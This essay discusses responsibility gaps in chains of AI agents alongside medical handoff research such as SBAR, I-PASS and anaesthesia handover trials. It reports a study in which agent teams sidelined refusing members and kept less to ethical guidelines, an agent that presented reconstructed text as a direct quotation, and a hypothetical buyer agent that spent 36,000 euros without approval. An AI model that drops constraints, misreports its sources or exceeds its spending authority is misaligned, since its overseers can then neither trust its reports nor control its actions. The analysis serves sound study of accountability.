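Many people were also involved in the laptop system, but none of them decided to order laptops without approval. One company trained the model, a programmer decided to show each agent only the previous agent's note, someone else wrote the researcher's instructions, and the purchasing manager put the system to work.

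Thompson did not conclude that nobody is responsible. In the 1980 article, Thompson rejected two familiar answers, holding the person at the top responsible and holding the organisation responsible as a whole. Thompson (2017) explains in *Designing Responsibility* that blaming only the organisation makes its members all equally guilty or all equally innocent, whatever each of them did. It is better to examine individuals more closely and reject their weaker excuses.

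One excuse is that someone else would have done the same thing. If this clears one person, it clears the others too, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it, assuming no other action was enough to cause it.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams built on the same model for business proposals, using requests based on cases in which US regulators had taken action against companies. When some agents in a team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and finished the proposal. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point scale for keeping to the model's ethical guidelines. The difference was still 2.27 points when refusals were left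 out. Shen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to agents that worked on a narrow part of the problem and lost sight of constraints on the whole. They designed the tasks to set profit against ethics, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary work.

People also plead ignorance. Thompson accepts this only if the ignorance was neither deliberate nor negligent. Executives are responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. By this standard, much of what looks like an accountability gap is ordinary negligence. The purchasing manager could not have predicted that the researcher would leave out one line that day, but experiments have repeatedly shown that agents drop conditions from their notes. A manager who lets an agent spend 36,000 euros based on such a note has taken a foreseeable risk.

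Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which no one involved is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility for the laptop order looks fragmented. The programmer can answer for the thin notes, and the manager for giving the buyer free use of the ordering account. Together, they are responsible for most of what went wrong.

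Thompson admits that this may not be enough, because the harm from an oil spill or a financial crisis can be greater than the individuals' combined mistakes seem to justify. *Designing Responsibility* proposes adding people, but with more precise duties. Named people would oversee the organisation's structure and correct its faults. They need enough independence to criticise the structure and enough inside knowledge to understand it, and these two needs can conflict. If they neglect the job, it is clear whom to blame for the next disaster.

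### The responsibility gap

The problem of many hands arises because too many people contributed. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, describes a different problem, in which no person had enough control. A candle illustrates how responsibility normally works. If someone burns down their house while using a candle properly, they are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because candles aren't supposed to explode and the user could not have planned for it. A machine's operating manual works in the same way, by setting out what the machine will do and so giving control of it to the operator. The argument about learning machines then has five steps:

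1. A person can justly be held responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives.
2. A machine that learns while it operates changes its own behaviour, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do in a given situation.
3. People often can't supervise such a machine, because it is too fast, knows more than they do, or would cost too much to watch.
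4. Society won't give these machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
5. There will therefore be more and more actions for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, and its maker could not have predicted or prevented this particular delay.

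Most language models don't change in this way while they work, because their training ends before anyone uses them. But the notes, memories and messages that an agent reads still shape its behaviour, and its developer can't foresee them all, so the second step holds in a slightly different form.

The third step is weaker in the laptop case because a person could approve each large order in a minute or two. If the company chose not to have anyone do so, it gave up control voluntarily. The step is stronger for a company whose agents place thousands of small orders a day.

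A more general reply is that the people who design and deploy a system remain answerable for those decisions, even if they can't predict each action that follows. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he accepts that the maker of the lifts might be responsible for selling them without adequate warning of the dangers, but he treats this as a separate issue. It is probably the main issue for a company that has lost 36,000 euros, because a person chose to let the agent place orders without a check and could have chosen otherwise.

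Matthias and Thompson disagree about what a person must be able to foresee to be responsible. For Matthias, knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is not enough to determine who is responsible for a particular failure, while for Thompson, anyone who knows that a kind of failure is likely has a duty to guard against it. Thompson's standard suits handoffs better because researchers have already documented the common ways notes fail. A smaller gap remains for kinds of failure that nobody had reason to expect. Matthias notes that society already spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance, so people harmed by such failures can still be compensated.

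### Can an AI agent be accountable?

If no person had control, it may seem natural to hold the agent itself accountable. Under Bovens's definition, the agent would have to explain its actions to a forum and could face sanctions.

Agents can explain their actions to some extent. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs, an agent presented reconstructed text as a direct quotation, then admitted this and withdrew the claim when another agent objected. Such an explanation is useful, but it is only more text from a model, so someone still has to compare it with the record.

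Sanctions are the greater obstacle to accountability, because an agent has no salary or career to lose. The company can restrict its permissions or switch it off. This can fix a problem, but there is little reason to think it works as a deterrent, because the next copy of the model won't remember the penalty unless someone tells it.

Cooper and colleagues also argue that computers lack the intentions that moral blame requires. They cite Nissenbaum's comparison with a bullet, which plays a part in causing a death but isn't to blame for it. *Responsibility without consciousness* (Lacey, 2015) traces one idea of answerability to Hart and Aristotle. On this view, answerability depends on the capacity to grasp the considerations that bear on an action and the capacity to direct one's own behaviour.

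A bullet has neither capacity, but a current agent may have at least one. In a simulated car market, an agent running Claude Opus refused to coordinate offers with other buyers, explaining that the plan amounted to bid rigging. It is an open philosophical question whether the agent understood that reason in the sense that matters for blame. Even if it did, that would not give a forum a way to penalise it.

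Blaming the agent can also keep people from looking for other causes. Nissenbaum observed that once people have found one explanation for a harm, they tend to underestimate what other people contributed. A company that blames the buyer for the laptops may never look at the programmer's decision to show each agent only one note.

A company can still give an agent a role. Hart's role responsibility comes from having a job to do, and assigning an agent a job can affect how it behaves. In another of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, an engineering agent needed a governance agent's approval to release its work. It could have created the approval file itself but declined, telling the governance agent that "a sign-off is your instrument, not mine". Roles also make omissions easier to find. If asking finance is the planner's job and the request is missing, the developer knows which agent's instructions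 to examine.

Owning a task doesn't make an agent accountable for the result. If a company's records name only the buying agent as accountable for a laptop purchase, they hide the accountability gap, because the finance director has no person to question.

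## Structured handoffs in medicine and their measured effects

Hospital staff can also lose both information and track of who is responsible when they hand over patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues analysed 74 safety reports about orthopaedic patients at two American trauma centres (*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, 2022). Four in ten described a communication breakdown between staff. Confusion about who was responsible for the patient (22%) was more common than inadequate handoff information (17%).

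Many hospitals have responded with structured handoffs, which prescribe what the sender covers and sometimes how the receiver replies.

### Why hospitals turned to structure

In teaching hospitals, many of the handoffs between shifts fall to residents, who are doctors in specialist training. Limits on residents' working hours led to shorter shifts and therefore more handoffs. Stenquist and colleagues cite an estimate that the number rose by 130 to 200%. (Whether changing doctors harms patients in itself is a separate question, with its own trials.)

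People receiving handoffs also know less about the patients than they used to. In the medical journal editorial *I-PASS handover system*, Shahian points out that nights and weekends often fall to doctors who cover many patients they have never met. These doctors depend heavily on what the day team passes on.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has listed better handoffs as a national safety goal since 2006, and the body that accredits residency programmes requires them to teach structured handoffs. *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions* (McCarthy, Motala and colleagues, 2025) cites the Joint Commission's estimate that communication failures played a part in 30% of malpractice claims and in more than 1,700 deaths over five years.

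Those figures cover every kind of communication, so they don't show how much harm comes from handoffs. McCarthy and colleagues quote a warning from an earlier review that a bad handoff is typically one of several failures behind an injury. This makes both the harm from bad handoffs and the benefit of better ones hard to measure.

### What an ordinary handoff contains

*What are covering doctors told about their patients?* reports what doctors at one teaching hospital said during handoffs without a set format. Researchers recorded eight teams handing over patients 503 times across 88 sessions. The median handoff took 35 seconds. Only half of the spoken handoffs described the patient's current condition, and in 59% the receiver asked no questions.

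Some doctors handed over the same patient more than once in a day, and recordings of 22% of these repeated handoffs contained omissions or distortions. Doctors covered more when they knew the patient, felt responsible for the patient or had a thorough written note, and when there was only one handoff that day.

A small later study, *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, compared doctors' handoffs with lists of what experts considered essential. On average, the doctors passed on about 52% of the essential information, and the experts judged more than 60% of what the doctors said to be unnecessary. These percentages are rough because experts often disagree about what is essential, but they suggest that doctors leave out essential information and may also spend much of a short handoff on things the receiver doesn't need.

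### SBAR

SBAR is a four-part format that nurses use widely, both at handoffs and when they phone a doctor about a patient who is getting worse. In an invented example, a nurse calls a doctor about a Mr Lee:

| Field | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | What is happening now | "Mr Lee has passed very little urine since this morning." |
| Background | The history that bears on it | "He came in yesterday with pneumonia, and he takes ibuprofen for his back." |
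| Assessment | What the speaker thinks is wrong | "I think his kidneys are getting worse." |
| Recommendation | What the speaker wants done | "Please see him within the hour and decide whether he needs a blood test." |

The last two fields matter most here. If a nurse reports only the first two, the doctor has to work out why the call is urgent. With a recommendation, the doctor also knows what the nurse is requesting and by when.

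*Exploring Communication Tools in Clinical Settings* (Chan, Poon and colleagues, 2026) lists several of the many variants of SBAR, including ISBAR, which begins by identifying the people involved, and iSoBAR, which ends with read-back and responsibility. Basic SBAR has no step for the receiver.

### I-PASS

A group of American paediatricians developed I-PASS for the handoffs between residents at the end of a shift. It has five parts, and the receiver supplies the last one. Suppose the doctor has now seen Mr Lee and hands him over to the night doctor at eight in the evening:

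| Field | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Whether the patient is stable, unstable or a "watcher", who might get worse | "Mr Lee is a watcher." |
| Patient summary | Diagnosis, recent events and treatment | "He's 68 and has pneumonia. He's passing little urine, so I stopped his ibuprofen and gave him fluids." |
| Action list | What the receiver has to do, and when | "Check his potassium at nine. I sent the blood at seven." |
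| Situation awareness and contingency planning | What may go wrong, and what to do if it does | "I'm worried about his kidneys. If the potassium is above 6, get a heart tracing and call the kidney team. If it's normal, repeat it at midnight, because it may still be rising." |
| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver restates the main points and asks questions | "So he's a watcher because of his kidneys. I'll check the potassium at nine and call the kidney team if it's above 6. Should I get the tracing before I call?" |

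The night doctor has forgotten the repeat test due at midnight. Because the synthesis leaves it out, the day doctor can notice the omission and say so. Without the synthesis, the day doctor would have gone home believing that the night doctor would do the test.

Shahian describes the synthesis as closed-loop communication, meaning that the sender learns what the receiver understood. Pilots, soldiers and nuclear plant operators routinely read back critical messages, but in medicine this is uncommon outside I-PASS, except perhaps when staff confirm an order given aloud or by phone. Shahian also says that ordinary handoffs often include severity, a summary and a task list, but have not usually included the last two parts of I-PASS, situation awareness with contingency plans and the receiver's synthesis.

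In the small study that used expert lists, every receiver asked questions to clarify the case, but only one summarised what they had heard, and only for one patient. Questions are not a substitute for such a synthesis, because a receiver who has misunderstood something may not know there is anything to ask.

A synthesis is also limited because it checks the receiver's understanding against what the sender has in mind. It catches a misheard number more readily than a fact the sender never thought to mention. The night shift could have read back the request about Mrs Smith's blood results and still not known why the test mattered. The contingency field would have been more useful because the day shift would have had to say what they were worried about to fill it in.

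### Passing twelve patients through five handovers

*An experimental comparison of handover methods* (Bhabra et al., 2007) measured how much information survives a series of handovers. Doctors passed on information about 12 fictional patients, with 20 facts each, through five consecutive handovers. They used speech alone, speech with the receiver taking notes, or speech with a printed sheet containing all the facts.

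With speech alone, 33% of the facts remained after the first handover and 2.5% after all five, an average of half a fact per patient. With note-taking, 92% remained after the first and 85.5% after all five. With the printed sheet, 99% remained after all five.

The note-taking result is better than the first handover would suggest. If each handover kept 92% of the facts that reached it, the share left after five would be

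0.92⁵ ≈ 0.66

or 66%. The actual figure was nearly 20 points higher. The last four handovers together kept 85.5/92, or 93%, of what had survived the first, which works out at about 98% each. Speech followed the same pattern at a much lower level. The first handover kept a third of the facts, and the later ones kept about half of what they received.

So the losses were not independent, and the most information was lost at the first handover. One likely reason is that some facts are harder to pass on than others. The first receiver misses most of the harder ones, leaving facts that doctors can easily hear, write down and read out again. A doctor with a written list can also copy it, which is easier than taking notes from someone talking.

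Bhabra and colleagues found that doctors lost important facts as often as minor ones, so a short list at the end of a chain of handoffs isn't a reliable summary of what matters.

The printed sheet did so well partly because nobody had to rewrite it. The fictional patients also didn't change between handovers, whereas a sheet about real patients goes out of date unless someone updates it. The experiment measured whether facts were retained, not whether a doctor would have acted on them.

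### The nine-hospital study

The best-known evidence that structured handoffs protect patients comes from *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014). Starmer, Spector and colleagues introduced I-PASS for residents at nine children's hospitals and compared 5,516 admissions before the change with 5,224 afterwards.

The study counted medical errors, which are failures in the process of care, and adverse events, which are harms caused by care. Nurses reviewed patients' records, orders and incident reports, and residents reported errors daily. Independent doctors then classified each case and judged whether better care could have prevented the harm.

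| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Non-preventable adverse events | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events by 30%. The second drop amounts to one fewer preventable adverse event for about every 70 admissions. Residents included more of the key information in their notes and spoken handoffs. The time they spent talking about each patient hardly changed, at 2.4 minutes before and 2.5 minutes after.

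The third row of the table makes the result more convincing. Better handoffs should not affect harm that nobody could have prevented. If the later patients had been healthier, or the nurses had looked less carefully, the rate of such harm would probably have fallen as well.

Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, and McCarthy and colleagues note that one of the other three recorded more errors afterwards. The rates of falls, medication errors, procedure-related errors and hospital infections didn't change, although the overall count of errors did.

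### What a before-and-after comparison cannot show

The study had no control group of hospitals that carried on as before during the same period, so nobody can tell how much errors would have fallen anyway. Hospitals run many safety projects at once, and staff may have become more careful for reasons unrelated to handoffs. They may also have worked more carefully because they knew that researchers were watching (the Hawthorne effect). The nurses who looked for errors could tell whether the hospital had introduced the programme, and this may have influenced what they recorded.

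The study also can't isolate the effect of the five fields. As McCarthy and colleagues describe it, the I-PASS programme included:

- a two-hour workshop, partly on teamwork
- an hour of role-play and simulation
- a computer module for private study
- training for senior doctors, who then observed handoffs and gave feedback
- a campaign to change the hospital's culture

A resident whose supervisor regularly listens to handoffs may take more care with any format, or with none.

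An earlier pilot by the same group combined an even more varied set of changes. On two wards of one children's hospital, the researchers introduced a different mnemonic, SIGNOUT?, moved handoffs to a quiet, private room, and brought residents together for one team handoff instead of several separate ones. Over 1,255 admissions, medical errors fell from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100 admissions, and preventable adverse events fell from 3.3 to 1.5. The quiet room may account for much of the improvement.

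The larger drop in errors came with a different mnemonic, which suggests, if anything, that the exact choice of fields matters less than the effort around them. The two studies are too different to settle this.

### From nine hospitals to thirty-two

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, extended the programme to 32 hospitals, 12 of them outside academic medicine. Most of the units provided general medical care to adults or children. Experienced doctors coached each hospital, with monthly calls and a site visit.

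The share of handoffs that usually or always included all five parts rose from 20% to 66% for spoken handoffs and from 10% to 74% for written ones. The clearest improvement was in the receiver's synthesis, which observers rated very good or excellent in 31% of cases before the programme and 83% afterwards.

Residents also reported less harm from bad handoffs. Major events fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per resident per year and minor events from 17.5 to 9.3, both drops of 47%. The decrease was not statistically significant at the non-academic hospitals.

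The larger number of hospitals doesn't make this stronger evidence than the 2014 study. Residents filled in a survey about how many of their recent patients had suffered because of a problematic handoff. About 59% of the surveys came back, and nobody searched the patients' records for harm. A resident who has just spent months learning a better method may be less inclined to blame a handoff when something goes wrong. The senior doctors who rated the handoffs also knew whether the programme had begun.

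The hospitals were probably keener than average, since 80 had applied and the organisers chose among them partly for their institutional support. Several of the researchers, including Starmer, hold equity in a company that trains hospitals to use I-PASS. The study's design predates the company, and statisticians with no link to the company analysed the data, but evidence from researchers with no stake in the method would carry more weight.

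### Randomised trials

Two randomised trials have tested I-PASS, both in intensive care. Each used a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit starts with its old practice and switches to the new one at a randomly chosen time. Researchers can then compare units that have switched with those that haven't.

Shahian's editorial accompanied a trial by Jorro-Barón and colleagues of the I-PASS handoff format in six children's intensive care units in Argentina. Staff followed the format much more closely after the units switched to it, but the rate of preventable adverse events was 60.4 per 1,000 days in hospital both before and after. The 95% interval for the change runs from a 26% reduction to a 34% increase.

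The trial therefore doesn't rule out a moderate benefit, but the 30% reduction in the nine-hospital study lies just outside the interval. The comparison is rough because one study counted events per day and the other per admission, and intensive care differs from an ordinary ward.

The other trial, by Parent and colleagues, covered eight intensive care units at two American teaching hospitals. Clinicians reported being badly prepared because of a poor handoff after 10.2% of the old handoffs and 7.2% of the new ones. There was no change in how long patients stayed in intensive care, how long they needed a ventilator, or how often they had to go back on one.

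Shahian argues that hospitals should adopt I-PASS regardless, calling the evidence that it works "overwhelming". Intensive care staff are already unusually careful, which leaves less room for improvement. Units waiting for their turn may start to improve their handoffs early because they know about the trial. Handoffs are also only one of many influences on whether a patient recovers, and a randomised trial may be a poor way to study a change in how people work together.

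These are good reasons why a trial might miss a real effect, but they don't show that the effect exists. Someone could use them to excuse a null result for almost any change in a hospital's routine. The practical case for adopting I-PASS is stronger than the claim about evidence, because it seems to do little harm, it takes little extra time, and it makes handoffs more complete. A hospital can reasonably use it without being sure that it will prevent injuries.

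A German trial comes closer to testing a checklist by itself. Doctors in seven intensive care units received brief instructions and a tablet with a version of SBAR that included read-back and risk. During control periods, the tablets instead showed a checklist of items such as vaccination and insurance, so that being in a study would affect both groups equally. Across 1,038 admissions, mortality, length of stay and readmissions to intensive care did not differ significantly.

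McCarthy and colleagues report that patients in the SBAR periods had worse organ-failure scores in their first day. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a version of the same review from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), says the scores were better. McCarthy and colleagues also report that the difference had disappeared at later checks. Whichever direction is correct, the difference is weak evidence about the checklist's effect.

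### When structure fails to help

A structured format can coincide with worse retention. In *Retention of information by emergency department staff at ambulance handover*, Talbot and Bleetman studied how much hospital staff remembered of what ambulance crews told them about patients. Staff accurately retained 56.6% of the information before one department introduced a structured format called DeMIST, and 49.2% of what crews told them in that format afterward.

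Talbot and Bleetman point out that emergency staff are distracted from listening because they are making their own first assessment of the patient while the crew is talking. DeMIST organised what the crew said but didn't remove that distraction. A synthesis, in which the receiver repeats the main points, might have helped more because it gives the receiver a reason to listen for them.

Other programmes improved handoff notes without measurably improving patient outcomes. Stenquist and colleagues adapted I-PASS for orthopaedic surgery and built a template into the electronic patient record. After 18 months, eight of nine elements appeared in handoffs significantly more often than before. But rates of readmission, infection, blood clots and delirium did not differ significantly between the 1,012 patients admitted before the change and the 972 admitted afterwards.

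Their study may have been too small to detect a difference, and a readmission can have many causes besides a handoff. Their programme was also lighter than the nine-hospital study's, with written instructions, reminders and the template instead of workshops and role-play. They checked whether each element was present in a note, but not whether it was accurate.

Staff may have put little judgement into some fields. They marked only 1.6% of patients as watchers, which Stenquist and colleagues think is too few, and they filled in the contingency field less often over time. A completed form can look like a good handoff even when nobody has thought about what might go wrong.

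Staff may also stop using the form. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) describes a written tool for senior hospital doctors and other clinicians who previously had no standard handoff process. Most said they were satisfied with handoffs during the pilot, but they used the tool only 45% of the time and stopped using it when the pilot ended.

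In interviews, the doctors handing over objected to writing an entry for every patient, even the stable ones. A night doctor covering about a hundred patients mainly needed to know which ones to worry about. Some senders suspected that the night staff never opened the notes. Many had dropped the form and preferred to send a chat message about the sickest patients, partly because a reply showed that the other doctor had received the message.

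Structured handoff protocols can cause omissions as well as prevent them. AHRQ PSNet's *Meta-analyses of the effects of standardized handoff protocols* (2017) summarises work by Keebler and colleagues, who pooled earlier studies and found that protocols increased the information passed on and improved patient outcomes. But handoffs sometimes took longer, and omissions persisted. Keebler and colleagues noted that staff using a protocol may leave out valuable information that it doesn't cover.

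### How certain the reviews are

McCarthy and colleagues searched a decade of research, up to mid-2024, for studies that measured patient safety when any of 12 handoff tools was used at shift changes or other handoffs within a hospital unit. Only SBAR and I-PASS had been studied more than once.

| Tool | Main evidence | Certainty that it improves patient safety |
|---|---|---|
| I-PASS | Ten studies of nine programmes, including two randomised trials | Moderate |
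| SBAR | Two earlier reviews and two newer studies, one of them randomised | Low |

McCarthy and colleagues rated the evidence for I-PASS "moderate". On study design alone, it would have rated low, because most of it comes from before-and-after comparisons. They raised the rating because there is a clear theory of why structure should work, similar methods have helped in fields such as aviation, and the studies described their settings and how staff carried out the programme. A reader who wants the rating to reflect only measured effects on patients might reasonably keep it at low.

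Almost all the evidence that I-PASS improves patient outcomes comes from its developers. Studies elsewhere, and those with stronger designs, more often found no benefit. McCarthy and colleagues suspect this is partly because those studies measured outcomes such as length of stay, which respond less to handoffs than a direct count of errors does. That is plausible for most of these studies, but it doesn't explain the Argentine trial, which counted preventable adverse events and still found no difference.

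The first difficulty with SBAR is getting people to use it. One of the two earlier reviews covered 28 controlled studies of SBAR training. The large improvements in how closely people followed the format all occurred in classrooms, while improvements on real wards were small or moderate. Ten of the studies measured clinical outcomes, but none of them also checked whether staff had followed SBAR or communicated more clearly, so a finding of no benefit could mean either that SBAR failed or that staff didn't use it.

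The two tools also have different users. The research on SBAR mostly concerns nurses, while all the evidence on I-PASS and patient outcomes concerns doctors. Nearly all of that evidence comes from teaching hospitals, where trainees often take part in handoffs and senior doctors are available to supervise them.

Recent work has done little to fill these gaps. Chan and colleagues looked for studies of handoff training published from 2015 onwards and found 17, only one randomised. The studies had about 39 participants on average and mostly measured outcomes such as communication, knowledge and confidence, not harm to patients. *Impact of I-PASS handover training on compliance and communication quality*, one of the newest studies of I-PASS, surveyed 13 people before a training course and about a week after. A week is too short to show whether participants would keep using the method, and sustained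 use is where the pilot for senior hospital doctors failed.

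## Whether the medical evidence applies to AI agents

Hospitals have tested structured handoffs for far longer than anyone has run teams of AI agents, so it is tempting to copy their methods. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. Patients do worse when their care changes hands.
2. They do worse because information gets lost.
3. Structured handoffs reduce this loss, and with it the harm.
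4. AI agents lose information in a similar way.
5. Software can reproduce whatever makes structure work in hospitals.

If all five claims are true, structured handoffs should make chains of agents safer. Data from more than a million operations support the claim that handing over care harms patients, but a randomised trial contradicts it.

### Does a change of anaesthetist harm patients?

During a long operation, one anaesthetist may hand the patient over to another and leave. A 2018 study examined such handovers among 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario, Canada. Of the patients handed over in this way, 44% died, were readmitted to hospital or had a major complication within 30 days, compared with 29% of the others.

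However, the two groups differed. Operations with a handover lasted a median of 275 minutes, compared with 180 for the rest, and 42% were urgent, compared with 27%. A long operation is more likely to outlast an anaesthetist's shift, and it is also more dangerous whoever is in charge. Length is therefore a confounder that makes both handovers and bad outcomes more likely, so the two would tend to occur together even if neither caused the other.

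The researchers therefore weighted the patients so that the two groups matched on the length and type of surgery, age, existing illnesses and other recorded features. This reduced the gap from 14.1 percentage points to 6.8 (95% interval 4.5 to 9.1), or about one extra bad outcome for every 15 handovers. But weighting can balance only recorded features. If an operation went wrong and then ran past the end of a shift, the records may not have shown that the problem came before the handover.

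In *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications*, O'Reilly-Shah, Melanson and colleagues (2019) showed that the link between handoffs and bad outcomes depends heavily on which factors are adjusted for. In 12,111 operations at two American hospitals, the odds of a bad outcome were 1.58 times as high when the supervising anaesthetist changed. Adjusting for age, sex and general health lowered this only to 1.51. Adding the length, complexity and starting time of the operation lowered it to 1.05, with an interval of 0.92 to 1.19, so no clear difference remained.

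The Ontario researchers also adjusted for the length of the operation and still found a gap. Complete handovers took place in 1.9% of operations in Ontario and 10.9% at the American hospitals. Perhaps the operations handed over in Ontario were more often already going badly, or perhaps the American staff were better at handing over because they did it more often.

Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes*, pooled 14 studies and estimated that the risk of death or complications was 1.44 times as high with a handover. But 13 of the 14 studies looked back at existing records, and pooling them doesn't remove the weakness they share.

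The fourteenth was HandiCAP, a randomised trial reported in *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality* (Meersch, Weiss and colleagues, 2022). It assigned 1,817 seriously ill patients at 12 German centres to a complete handover or to none. Within 30 days, 30% of the handover group and 33% of the other group had died, returned to hospital or had a serious complication. The difference was −2.5 percentage points (95% interval −6.8 to 1.9). None of the hospitals used a standard handover protocol, so such protocols can't explain the lack of harm. Being watched by researchers is also unlikely to have made the anaesthetists take special care. According to ESAIC, a European society of anaesthetists, those in the operating room didn't know which patients were in the study, although their supervisors did.

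Even the low end of the Ontario estimate, 4.5 points, is above the top of the trial's interval, so confounding probably explains much of the Ontario gap.

HandiCAP does not rule out a smaller harm, such as an increase of 1.9 percentage points, which would mean one more bad outcome for about every 53 handovers. The trial covered scheduled operations, and handovers in emergencies may be riskier. It also measured only the net effect of changing anaesthetists, so harm from lost information and benefits such as relief from fatigue may have cancelled each other out.

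The trial also tested a fairly forgiving kind of handover. *Tacit Handover, Overt Mishap* (Cooper and Kamdar, 2010) points out that the patient and the monitors stay in the room, and the two anaesthetists almost always speak face to face. A buyer agent that receives only the planner's note has much less information. HandiCAP's handovers more closely resemble the condition in which Liu's new agents had the full record and did as well as the agents they replaced.

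Studies of agents' logs can be confounded in the same way. Long and difficult tasks fill the context window sooner, so systems compact the context or hand over the work more often. These tasks are also more likely to fail for other reasons, so a higher failure rate among runs with more handoffs is poor evidence that the handoffs caused the failures.

### What a fresh pair of eyes can catch

A handover can also help, because the new anaesthetist may notice something the first one missed, such as falling blood pressure or an empty vaporiser (the device that supplies anaesthetic vapour). The original evidence for this is a 1982 study of more than 1,000 critical incidents in anaesthesia. *The Evidence Base for Optimal Conduct of Handoffs* (Agarwala and Lane-Fall, 2017) reports that 96 of the incidents involved one anaesthetist relieving another. In 28 of those 96, the new anaesthetist discovered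 an error or other lapse in care, while in 10 the handover helped to cause the problem.

These counts probably make the newcomers look better than they were, because someone who finds an empty vaporiser recognises the problem, while a fact that nobody passed on may never come to light. Preliminary results from one hospital in 1978 were less favourable, with changes of staff causing as many incidents as they uncovered. The 1982 evidence also concerns short breaks, after which the first anaesthetist returns, so it is weaker evidence about permanent handovers.

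A study of more than 140,000 operations in 2016 also found 6.7% fewer adverse outcomes when staff took breaks. Agarwala and Lane-Fall suggest this may be because the person covering the break notices problems, or because a hospital with enough staff to give breaks also has enough to help in a crisis.

Newcomers don't always use the opportunity. Randell, Wilson and Woodward's *The Importance of the Verbal Shift Handover Report* (2011) cites studies of hospital wards in which arriving staff judged how completely the previous shift had done its work, but also studies in which they seldom asked questions, so the handover was closer to a report than a conversation.

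Handoffs between AI agents may bring less benefit than handoffs between clinicians. If the receiver runs the same model as the sender, it will probably overlook many of the same things because both had the same training. Shekkizhar and colleagues also found that agents seldom check one another's claims.

Instructions can change this, as they did when Sun and colleagues told receivers to check for authorisation. A system's designer may therefore get some of the benefit of fresh eyes by telling the receiver what to doubt and giving it access to the evidence.

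### Whether lost information causes the harm

The Ontario study recorded whether one anaesthetist had replaced another, but not what they told each other, so it can't show how much of any harm came from lost information. Individual cases are better evidence that lost information can cause harm.

Cooper and Kamdar discuss a patient with a spinal drain, a thin tube that removes fluid from around the spinal cord. The drain was stuck, so an anaesthetist and a neurosurgeon planned to remove it under general anaesthesia, and both wrote the plan in the patient's chart. The next morning, all five anaesthetists on duty heard about the plan. But the case was delayed until the evening, when an on-call anaesthetist who didn't know the plan offered to "take care of the spinal drain case". The head anaesthetist agreed but didn't mention the plan. The on-call anaesthetist didn't read the chart and pulled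 on the drain while the patient was awake. It broke, and the neurosurgeon had to operate to remove the piece left inside.

The plan was in the chart and the head anaesthetist remembered it, but it didn't reach the person who needed it. The word "drain" on the schedule made the job seem routine, and access to a record helps only if something prompts the receiver to look. An AI system can fail in the same way if it stores the full record but the receiver never opens it.

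Lost information may not have been the only cause. Cooper and Kamdar suggest that the on-call anaesthetist may not have known that such drains can break, and that junior staff can find it hard to ask a senior colleague an obvious question. A handover can also go wrong because two people work differently. One anaesthetist may dilute a drug to a strength that the colleague taking over doesn't expect, and that colleague, if distracted, may misread the label or not read it.

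### Structure in the operating room

I-PASS is the best-tested hospital handoff format, but the evidence that it prevents harm is mixed. The evidence from anaesthesia is newer and has similar weaknesses.

In 2019 an American medical centre began promoting a handover tool in its electronic records. *Quality Improvement Initiative Increased Patient Safety and Reduced Adverse Effects During Handovers* (Wake Forest University School of Medicine, 2023) reports that use of the tool rose from about 30% to 90%, and that the risk of handover-related harm fell over the same period. The study covered more than 120,000 operations.

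*Checklist for intraoperative handoffs* (Yaster, Schwartz and Heitmiller) concludes that the tool worked, but also quotes the limits the study's researchers acknowledged. The fall in risk was modest, all the data came from one institution, and nobody checked whether staff used the tool properly or whether handoffs improved. Other changes over the same years could explain the result.

A randomised trial that aims to compare a handoff aid in the electronic record with routine handoffs in about 4,500 patients may give a clearer answer. Syfrah, a website that tracks clinical trials, lists the trial as recruiting.

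HandiCAP suggests that the trial may find little benefit from a form. If unstructured handovers cause no harm on average, a form has no average harm to remove. It could still improve outcomes by preventing information loss while keeping the benefits of a rested newcomer, but the gain would probably be smaller than if handovers were harmful overall.

### How agents differ from hospital staff

Some of the problems that hospital forms address barely exist in software, and software has others that hospitals don't.

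| | Hospital staff | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Often retell or retype facts, and lose some | Can pass on an exact copy made by software |
| Endurance | Tire during a shift | Don't tire, but may do worse as the context window fills |
| Past records | Can return to the patient's chart | Can return to the record if they have access, but can read only part of a long one at once |
| Point of view | Differ in training and experience | May run the same model and share its blind spots |
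| Doubt | Sometimes question the sender | Seldom do so without instructions |

Exact copying matters most for fixed facts. Like the printed sheet in Bhabra and colleagues' experiment, a program can preserve these facts in the laptop order by attaching the office manager's original conditions to every note. No agent then has to remember the price limit or decide whether it is relevant.

A form is more useful for things an agent has to work out or judge, such as which supplier looks unreliable. Even there, required fields can expose missing content, but they won't reveal that a price in a completed field is wrong. *AgentAsk* (2025) classifies errors in 824 annotated cases of messages between agents. Corrupted intermediate results account for 36.8%, missing content for 29.1%, ambiguous references for 27.3% and a mismatch between an agent and its role for 6.8%.

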